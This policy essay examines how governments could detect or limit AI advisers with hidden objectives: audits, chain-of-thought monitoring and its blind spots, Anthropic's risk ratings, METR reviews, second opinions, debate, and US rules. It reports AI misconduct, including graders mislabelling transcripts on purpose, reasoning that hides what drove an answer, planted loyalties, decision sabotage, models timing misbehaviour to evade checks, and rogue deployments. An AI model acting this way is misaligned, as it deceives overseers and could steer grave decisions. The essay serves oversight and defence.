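A ministry could make its tests for hidden objectives more realistic by replaying past crises from its own files, giving the model only what officials knew at the time. A famous crisis and its outcome may be in the model's training data, so incidents that never became public would work better. Only people with access to those files could run such a test.

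AI graders are another weak point. Auditors often ask models to label transcripts, and in the mislabelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, some models gave false labels when they objected to what a true label would lead to. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7, alone or alongside other models, to run or score parts of the audit. It trusted these graders mainly because of dozens of hours of human review. A grader and an audited model from the same company may also share a bias that neither would flag.

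### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning has been one of the most useful sources of evidence, but it may be getting less useful. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

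A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer. Anthropic found that Opus 4 was inconsistent about including this, and said it had no test of faithfulness that it trusted. Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. If developers penalise a model for alarming reasoning, it may learn to write reassuring reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic said it had moved away from such pressure in newer models, but Mowshowitz reads the company's August 2026 report as disclosing that it had exposed reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

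A hidden bias in a model's advice might never appear in its written reasoning. If the bias affected how the model weighed a troop movement, the model could judge the movement hostile and honestly describe how it reached that view, and a reader would see what looks like an ordinary analyst's judgement.

Another problem is that companies have designed monitoring after release largely to catch harmful actions. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude. Automated monitors mainly check steps in which the model uses a tool, such as running a program, and a second stage filters what they flag. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. People then review about 50 records a week. Anthropic samples only a tiny fraction of the traffic that shows no sign of tool use. This approach makes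 sense for catching a model that tampers with code, but it could miss a slanted briefing, which a model can write without using tools.

According to Anthropic's account of the break-ins, its monitors missed one at a real company for about seven months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for outside evaluators, it came across a set of records that it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic assessed as very low risk in February. The model was not pursuing a secret aim, so the February finding on hidden goals may still be right. But a misleading paragraph in a briefing would be much harder to find than the break-in that Anthropic's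 monitors missed.

### Models on classified networks

Developers know least about how governments use their models. Anthropic said that its limited view of government use made it harder to test models in conditions realistic enough to be confident of catching a planted backdoor. It had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought such an attack was unlikely to succeed.

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers an audit of Claude Gov, a variant of Sonnet 4.5 that the company lightly retrained to refuse fewer requests in classified settings. The audit looked only at behaviour, because Anthropic argued that the original model's audit already covered most of the rest. The audit found little or no change in deception or sabotage. Claude Gov cooperated more with requests that would normally count as misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended.

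Claude Gov also mentioned less often that it might be in a test. Anthropic does not think the model had become worse at recognising tests. Models tend to bring up testing when they refuse something, so a model that refuses less will mention testing less. Auditors therefore have less evidence about whether Claude Gov, which works on classified material, recognises tests.

A classified network also looks different from a laboratory. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 was very bad at choosing when to misbehave if checks came at random, but somewhat competent when monitored work differed obviously from unmonitored work. Classification markings and named military units could make that difference obvious. An agency can reduce this risk by running its own checks on its own network, where a model can't easily tell a test from real work.

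### Anthropic's assessment of governments

Anthropic has published the most direct assessment of what a hidden objective could do inside a government. The assessment lists several ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, including "decision sabotage within major governments". Anthropic considers governments the largest source of risk after AI developers.

The pilot report of October 2025 and the report on Opus 4.6 of February 2026 rate the same three protections:

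| Protection | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments make limited use of the model | Strong | Moderate |
| The model has no consistent tendency to sabotage decisions | Strong | Strong |
| Someone would notice the sabotage | Moderate | Weak |

The discussion of governments does not explain the lower ratings. The passage on monitoring is almost word for word the same in both reports, so Anthropic seems to have become less confident in the same argument. In both, Anthropic says it can see much less of what happens at other organisations than at its own. It still expects operators to have a fairly good chance of noticing suspicious reasoning or "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations", but a competent adviser would not make such recommendations.

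Anthropic wrote in October that governments' caution about new technology "will prevent" the very wide adoption that a model would need. In February, it wrote that caution "likely will prevent" such adoption.

The only strong protection left is the absence of any consistent tendency, and it depends on audits. Based on "a few very lightweight assessments", Anthropic says it does not expect its models to behave differently in government work. It considers this largely sufficient to rule out the risk because it believes a model would have to act often and in many contexts to influence key decisions.

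This last step is doubtful for decisions about war. A model with the goal of lasting control over a government would probably have to steer many decisions, giving auditors many chances to catch it. But a model could also change one grave decision and otherwise give honest advice. A model might be misaligned only in rare situations such as a crisis, and Anthropic itself says that its case against misalignment limited to particular situations is weaker than its case against goals that a model pursues everywhere.

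Anthropic's conclusion may still be right for the danger it set out to assess, a model acting to extend its own power or interests. Pushing two countries towards war would not obviously serve that aim. A model secretly loyal to someone might have a reason to do it, since that person could want exactly one decision changed, but the report leaves aside threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

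### Has the assumption about governments held?

The conclusions of both reports depend partly on the assumption that no major government relies heavily on Claude in a way that would let it heavily influence high-stakes decisions. In October the company said this assumption would be in doubt if someone credibly reported such use of any language model in a government where Claude was deployed. In February it changed the condition to the company gaining credible evidence of such use.

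The version of the February report that METR (2026) first reviewed is dated 11 February. By then American planners had used Claude in the raid on Venezuela, and on 28 February Claude was reportedly helping to choose and rank targets in Iran. The assumption had probably failed by the end of the month if high-stakes decisions include what to bomb on the first day of a war. No public evidence contradicts it on a narrower reading that covers only decisions such as whether to start the war, but the broader reading seems more natural because Anthropic's wording is general.

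The Pentagon's later move to other companies' models reduces the risk from Claude but does not restore the assumption, because the test covers any language model in a government that still uses Claude. Anthropic presumably wrote the test this way because officials who rely heavily on one model have shown they are willing to rely on others. Maven's rapid growth also makes it harder to count on governments adopting AI slowly.

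Another of the report's conditions may have failed. Anthropic says it would need to revisit its conclusions if a model worked in a setting where one of the pathways clearly applied but fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. It does not say whose staff would count. Anthropic's own staff could not see how the military was using Claude, and it is unclear how many engineers at the Pentagon or Palantir watched for misaligned advice as well as software faults.

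Reliance also appears to be growing outside the military. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that individual officials and contractors use Claude for surveillance work that once needed teams of analysts. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," said Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. Klein thought AI was making this work cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic could detect these cases, but it can't count on being able to do so on a classified network.

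### Why the pathway disappeared and came back

Anthropic's next assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), left governments out. Published in April, it covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to a small group of customers. According to the report, Anthropic did not consider the risks from outside use because the limited release had reduced them so much. The omission therefore reflected how Anthropic had released one model, while older Claude models stayed in wide use, and did not mean that the company thought governments had become safer.

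The pathway returned in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), under the name of undermining decisions within major governments. This edition assesses the company's models more broadly, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, rather than a single restricted release. That probably explains why outside use is included again.

In the August argument, Anthropic makes a series of general claims and applies them to all eight pathways, rather than relying mainly on separate ratings for each protection. The most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to reliably plan and act against their overseers without leaving evidence. If this is wrong, much of the rest of the argument fails, because Anthropic repeatedly treats a lack of evidence of misalignment as a sign that models are not misaligned.

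Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm at outside organisations is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated", because outsiders use its models less and more cautiously than its own staff do. How much a model is used is a reasonable guide to the risk of it tampering with AI research, which might take many attempts. It is a much weaker guide to the risk in a government, where one summary can matter more than a year of routine work.

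The August report also rates the risk of deliberately planted misalignment as low. It argues that misalignment would be hard to plant unnoticed and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that someone might plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause much more harm than they intended. For example, a foreign intelligence service might want only to make a rival more hesitant over one disputed island, but the flaw might also keep the rival from preparing for an attack.

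Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz was inclined to call it "medium", but noted that these words have no strict definitions.

### Outside reviews by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, the grounds for calling the risk low will weaken as models improve, even if nothing else gets worse.

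Reviewers of Anthropic's report called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would have trusted it too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review.

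METR had much better access for a later review of a different risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. More access of this kind would make audits more convincing, but evaluators still couldn't see what a model does on a military network unless the government gave them access too.

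METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments, in which copies of a model run without the company's permission or control. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary, METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very robust. METR explicitly left indirect undermining of human control out of the assessment, according to the same summary.

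An adviser that gradually steers its users would presumably belong in that excluded category. METR had good reason to start with rogue deployments, which leave traces in computer logs and are fairly clearly defined. But its finding that agents could not keep a rogue deployment going provides little evidence about decision sabotage, because a model can slant a briefing without leaving the system its users deployed it on.

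### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There seems to be no comparable public assessment of decision sabotage in governments for OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's models. Both companies have published frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for, but they treat influence over people differently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks as possible sources of severe harm, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

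Testing whether a model can manipulate people is useful, but it does not show whether the model would do so unprompted while advising a minister. Both companies also study deception and hidden goals more generally, and their private work for governments may go further than their published research.

This gap matters more now that the Pentagon has moved most of its classified work away from Claude. Anthropic's assessment has serious weaknesses, but outsiders can at least read its assumptions and compare them with events, which they cannot yet do for the ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok models that American officials now use.

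## Organising decisions so that no single adviser can steer them

A government that can't verify an AI adviser's goals can still limit how much the adviser influences any one decision. Most of the ways to do this are older than AI, including second opinions, an appointed sceptic, a waiting period and a review afterwards. They work against honest mistakes as well as hidden objectives, so a ministry can use them without knowing which it faces. But each catches only some faults, and several work well only if advisers fail independently, which AI models often don't.

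### Writing down a judgement first

Leaders and their analysts can write down their own estimate and preferred course of action before they see the AI's. This makes deference harder, because anyone who then changes their mind will notice and can explain why. It also protects against sycophancy if staff keep what they wrote from the model.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to a model. They call their evidence anecdotal. They describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system running on GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulation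 and a test on predicting how share prices react to mergers, where machine search was more useful after experts had narrowed the question than before.

People who write down an answer may still abandon it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people recorded whether a claim about COVID-19 was true and then questioned an AI adviser that argued for one side. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, people kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Making people think first can also lead them to reject good advice more often, as Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) note in their review of earlier research in *Does More Advice Help?*. A leader in a hurry may write down a number after glancing at the briefing, and even an honest first estimate may rest on summaries that the same model wrote earlier.

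### Two models that fail together

A second model from a different maker can expose a mistake, a slant or a hidden objective that the first model doesn't share. Suppose each of two advisers misleads the leader in 5% of cases. The chance that both do so in the same case is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each adviser's failure rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. Independent advisers would both mislead in 0.25% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, they would both do so in 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or about 3.1% of cases, which is 12 times as often. The second adviser then removes only about two-fifths of the original 5% risk, and only if staff resolve every disagreement correctly.

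Published correlations are often about this size. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the right and wrong answers of 15 models on two sets of questions. The average correlation between models from different makers was 0.46 on one set and 0.38 on the other, not much below the 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same maker. With correlations of 0.46 and 0.38, the two advisers would both mislead in 2.4% and 2.1% of cases respectively.

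Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models, so a second opinion may become less useful as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A leader who saw only the majority's answer would sometimes miss a correct minority answer.

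Forecasting is closer to what leaders need. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. The 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. If an event happens, everyone who gave it less than a 100% chance has erred in the same direction, so even forecasters who reason independently will have correlated errors.

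Some pairs of models seem much more independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on one test, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A ministry would therefore do better to measure the correlation between the models it plans to use, on the kinds of questions it will ask them, than to assume that models from different companies will answer differently.

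Adding models helps less than the correlations between pairs of them suggest. All 67 models that Chen examined missed the same 17 of 330 problems on a mathematics test, about 2.5 times as many as those correlations predicted. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if failures had been independent.

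These studies measure mistakes, and hidden objectives may follow a different pattern. A loyalty planted at one company should not appear in another company's model, unless both models were trained on the same poisoned documents or one was trained on the other's answers. Adding a model from a second company therefore probably protects better against a planted loyalty than against a slant shared by the whole industry. But the government then has to pay for, secure and test both models, and staff under time pressure may read only the answer that arrives first.

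### When rival advisers bring out the truth

The theory of cheap talk explains when a leader benefits from a second biased adviser. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two experts who both know the truth and speak publicly, one after the other, to a leader who knows their biases. If both lean the same way, the leader gains nothing by adding the more biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists or an extremist speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that allowing rebuttal can lead the experts to reveal the whole truth. Krishna and Morgan also note that a leader would gain if neither expert knew about the other. This is hard to arrange with two ministers but easy with two AI models, which staff can run separately.

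A leader can learn more from advisers when the decision has several parts. Suppose the leader must decide how many troops to call up and how harsh a note to send the neighbour. One adviser always wants more troops, the other always wants a harsher note, and neither has a stake in the other question. If the leader asks each adviser only about the question in which it has no stake, neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that full honesty is generally possible in such cases, however extreme the advisers are. Battaglini's 1999 draft requires that both advisers see the truth, report separately and are biased in known directions that don't lie along the same line. The draft also shows that when there is only one question, full honesty breaks down if advisers make even rare mistakes.

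Direct opponents can also force each other to be honest. In the earlier persuasion example, the adviser gave 60 warnings in 100 crises, half of them false, and each was just enough to make the leader mobilise. Suppose a rival who opposes mobilisation commissions a separate report that is reassuring in every quiet case and before 29 of the 30 attacks. When a warning is paired with a reassuring report, the leader's estimate of the chance of attack is 29/59, or about 49%, and the leader does not mobilise. The first adviser now gets mobilisation in only one crisis out of 100 instead of 60, and would do better by revealing everything, which would lead to mobilisation in 30.

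*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves that when there are only two possibilities, such as attack or no attack, advisers with directly opposed aims will always end up revealing the truth. The proof assumes that each adviser can produce independent evidence, and the result can fail if the evidence available to them is very limited. Two models that read the same intercepts are closer to this limited case than to a prosecutor and a defence lawyer with their own investigators.

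Competition between advisers can help even when they are not exact opponents. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each of which favours a different company's drugs. Competition between the models can serve the doctor about as well as one honest model would, because the doctor's aims are close to a weighted average of the models' aims. It would not help a leader whose advisers all favour force more than the leader does, since no average of their aims would match the leader's.

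All these results assume that the leader knows the advisers' leanings or how they choose what to report. Two models with the same hidden leaning would appear to agree. But a government can create known leanings by openly telling one adviser to argue for mobilisation and another against it.

### Arguing the other side

Experiments on AI debate test roughly this arrangement. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among people who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among people who heard a single adviser that was right half the time.

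Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The debate group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. Accuracy was highest when the researchers combined people's separate votes after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones. This raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A cabinet might therefore collect written votes before its members start talking.

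AI judges did not reliably benefit from reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. A ministry that let a model pick the winner would also be relying on a single adviser again.

Second opinions do not always make decisions more accurate. Lu and colleagues had people judge whether film reviews were positive, with help from an AI. When people always saw a second opinion, they accepted less wrong advice from the AI but rejected more correct advice, and their overall accuracy did not improve. It made no difference whether people were told the opinion came from a person or another AI. People who could ask for a second opinion sometimes did better, but only when it usually agreed with the AI.

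In a crisis, the best option may be one that neither side has mentioned, whereas in the debate experiments one of the two answers was always right. An AI sceptic from the same maker as the main adviser may also share its hidden objective and argue badly on purpose, so a person or another company's model is a safer choice. Each task in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, which is practical for one claim but not for every claim in a long briefing. The sceptic's paper is also likely to be the first thing a hurried leader skips.

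### Finding what the adviser left out

To catch omissions, staff need to read some of the original material. Suppose an adviser has ignored 40 reassuring reports out of the night's 4,000. A random sample of 100 items has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If the adviser ignored only four, the chance is about 10%. At two minutes an item, five analysts could read the sample in 40 minutes. Somebody other than the adviser must draw the sample, and the analysts have to know enough to recognise what matters. Staff who are short of time will probably read the items cited in the adviser's summary, which are the least likely to reveal an omission.

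Staff can also require a list of the options that the adviser or the planners rejected, with reasons. This would help if someone had considered neutral observers on the border and dropped the idea, but not if nobody had thought of it. In another exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, army strategists and an AI system worked on the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the strategists nor the AI raised it, so the lead facilitator had to. One remedy is to have an official write a separate list of options before seeing the AI's. An AI with a hidden objective could still give false reasons for rejecting an option, and few leaders will read a list of rejected options an hour before a deadline.

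A ministry can also restrict what the system may recommend. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to use AI only for defined tasks on which it has been tested. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston, for example, may not work in Germany. They also advise examining predictions of human behaviour especially closely. They worry most about all-purpose assistants, because users will use them for untested tasks. Under a strict rule, the adviser might summarise reports and list options but never rank them or estimate the chance of an attack. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes such an interface, which lets people explore the evidence and its uncertainty without giving a recommendation.

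Barring an AI system from giving forecasts or recommendations removes the single number that a leader might defer to, but it also gives up a forecast that may be better than the staff's own. The system could still select evidence that favours one option. In an emergency, someone will probably ask it what it would do.

### Pauses, logs and practice

A required pause before an irreversible step gives people time to find any of these faults, if they use it to check. Rereading the same briefing for twelve hours will not reveal what it left out. Leaders will also be tempted to waive the pause when they feel most certain, which may be when an adviser has misled them.

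Reviewing logs after decisions can reveal patterns that no single briefing shows. The adviser in the earlier example adds 10 points only when this would carry an estimate past 50%. If its unaltered estimates for 200 decisions were evenly spread, reviewers would expect about 20 in each ten-point band, but they would find almost none between 40% and 50% and about 40 between 50% and 60%. Such a review works only if the adviser steers many decisions, and it comes too late if the first decision it steers starts a war.

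Reviews can also change how people use AI. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. Officials who expect a reviewer to count how often they agreed with the AI may start rejecting sound advice. Reviewers can reduce this risk by judging officials' reasons, whether they accepted or rejected the advice.

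In exercises, organisers can plant bad advice and count how many people catch it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend showing planners where models fail before anyone uses the models in real operations. Organisers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones staff miss. If staff catch 6 of 20 planted errors and also find 3 real ones, there were probably about 10 real errors, of which they missed 7. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot. The exercises take up staff time and may teach people to distrust good advice. Organisers will also learn little about a real crisis from an exercise at a relaxed pace, so they need to impose realistic deadlines.

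These safeguards help only if the staff can stop using the system. They may need to stop because it breaks down, because investigators find that someone has tampered with it, or because, as Wilcox and Metcalf warn, planners no longer understand their own plan. Müller and colleagues call for emergency plans that keep a shutdown from spreading to other systems. A ministry could also have its analysts write some assessments without AI every month. This would be slower, but it would preserve their skills and provide something to compare with the model's work. The ministry would also have to keep enough analysts, because 20 people can't take over work that 2,000 used to do, however skilled they are.

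### The people who fit the system in

Someone has to turn these rules into software and office routines. Müller and colleagues call these people integrators. They work between the developers, who may know little about politics or war, and the leaders and officers who use the system, who may know little about AI.

Integrators' choices can decide whether a safeguard works. Suppose one model puts the chance of an attack at 55% and another at 35%. An integrator who wants a tidy screen might display only the average, 45%, and the leader would not learn that the models disagreed. Integrators may also decide which reports the model receives, whether the summary links to them, which option appears first and how large a disagreement triggers an alert.

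A well-designed system can still fail in use. Müller and colleagues give the example of Japanese naval codes in 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" stood for Midway, so they arranged a false message about a water shortage there. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed to the Americans that Midway was the target of the coming attack. Better training and rules for changing codewords might have prevented this.

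People rarely notice integrators who do their job well, and tend to blame the design or the user when something goes wrong. Integrators also have less power than the people they serve. A minister can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants. Users may press them to simplify. Müller and colleagues cite American military planning tools from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided richer features. A system for heads of government has too few users to compare rival designs with the usual tests.

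Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, regular discussions with users, clear documentation and minimum standards. These measures would help with honest mistakes. But an integrator who wanted to steer a decision could do so without altering the model, so a ministry should also require a second person to approve changes to what the leader sees.

### From the first report to the order

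In the mobilisation example, the leader writes down "30%, private warning" at the start of the evening. Staff withhold this note and the 50% threshold for mobilising from both AI systems, because an adviser with access to the threshold can steer the decision more precisely. Overnight, the two systems, which come from different makers, separately summarise the 4,000 reports. One puts the chance of an attack at 55% and the other at 38%.

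The staff show the leader both figures and look for the cause of the difference. One summary mentions a cable about the neighbour holding an exercise every year at this time, and the other leaves it out. Analysts read the cable, check it against satellite pictures from previous years and settle on 35%. Neither model is allowed to rank the courses of action, so officials draw up the list, and a diplomat assigned to oppose mobilisation adds the option of neutral observers. The leader sends a private warning, recalls officers from leave and asks for a new assessment at noon.

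The night could also go badly if both models share a slant. They might both leave out the cable and report 55% and 53%, which would look like confirmation. The analysts' random sample of 100 reports has only a 2.5% chance of including the cable. The main obstacles to a needless mobilisation would then be the leader's own first estimate, the diplomat's objections and the required pause.

### What the checks cost in speed

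One objection to such rules is that an enemy without them will act faster. Some decisions are too urgent for these rules. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no time to debate, so commanders have to do the checking in advance. They can decide which threats the system may respond to, test it on those threats and limit it to actions such as shooting down the missile.

Full mobilisation takes days, so a 12-hour pause does much less harm. Suppose the leader believes there is a 55% chance of an attack, equally likely to come at any time in the next ten days. The chance that it comes during the pause is 55%/20, or 2.75%. If the true chance of an attack is 35%, mobilising would be wrong 65% of the time and not mobilising 35% of the time, so discovering the error would cut the risk of choosing wrongly by 30 percentage points. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the pause is worthwhile when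 it has more than about a 9% chance of revealing such an error (2.75/30). The pause probably does even less harm than this calculation assumes, because 12 hours of calling up reservists would not make the country ready anyway.

Preventing a single adviser from steering a decision depends on someone else judging how urgent it is. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional crisis in which an AI system says that each minute of delay raises the risk by 42%, then starts a 60-second countdown. An adviser that can set the deadline can avoid every check that takes longer. A foreign government that knows about a fixed 12-hour pause before a decision could time an attack to exploit it. Leaders may therefore want to keep the length of the pause secret and use the time for reversible steps, such as moving fuel and recalling officers.

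## Laws and policies on who must decide

Governments could require their officials to take precautions like these, but few have. Most existing rules cover machines that act by themselves, such as weapons that choose their own targets. They contain little about machines that advise the person giving the order.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before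 formal development and again before the armed forces field them, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Suppose an AI adviser recommends a building, an officer approves it and a guided missile hits it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the officer selected the target, and no clause covers how the officer came to choose that building. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap. The gap is not quite complete, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that identify and rank targets, so ranking software built into a weapon must meet the directive's standards. A planning platform that serves many weapons is much harder to fit under that definition, and a model that writes a paper on whether a neighbouring country will attack is clearly outside it.

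Even for weapons, the directive requires less than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the current version does not apply to the CIA. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The same article says it is unclear how the directive would classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders.

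In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version.

### Orders to move faster

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most advanced available, within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules not set by statute. The strategy changed the meaning of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. The term now includes using models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

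Software can test a model on thousands of invented crises in much less than 30 days. Specialists need longer to judge the answers, and officers need longer to learn where the model tends to go wrong. Kane and Chaudhry argue that officers will distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, so hasty adoption could defeat its own purpose. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so it may not move as fast as its strategy requires.

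Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum binds the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and covers all their AI systems, so it does apply to AI advisers. It requires these systems to be reliable and controllable and forbids agencies to "embed ideological bias" in them. It does not require anyone to form their own judgement before acting on a system's advice.

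The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help prevent someone from planting a secret loyalty through a software update, provided the officials approving the update could recognise the loyalty, but it would not help if the loyalty was already in the model on delivery.

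Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for not naming an office to make sure AI systems are reliable, or directing money to the work. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the memorandum gives the defence secretary (acting through the head of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But it does not specify who must run the tests or who can stop a model that fails them.

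### Too few people to check

In Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress provided for a Pentagon team to assess and oversee AI models, and required the team to develop a standard assessment method. Because this duty is in statute, the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay for more testing before the method is finished, since officers already use the models.

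The office that oversees responsible military AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to the audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI at that time, or 126 for each member of the office's staff. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the army, navy and other parts of the department do much of the work themselves.

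They were supposed to coordinate through a council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council has since met but still has no charter. The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, on the council and on staffing.

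The Pentagon also moved its chief AI office down a level in August 2025. The office used to report to the deputy defence secretary and now reports to the research chief, Emil Michael. The officials responsible for checking models therefore work for someone who wants to adopt new models quickly.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put the directive's standard of human judgement into law. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses and require systems to record how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such records would have helped investigators at Minab establish what Maven recommended and why. The bill covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to targeting software, but it does not clearly apply to advice on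 whether to start a war. It would rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the Senate and House versions of the bill. The committee's AI rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

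Governments have promised more about AI and nuclear weapons than about AI and war in general. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or set up any way to check it.

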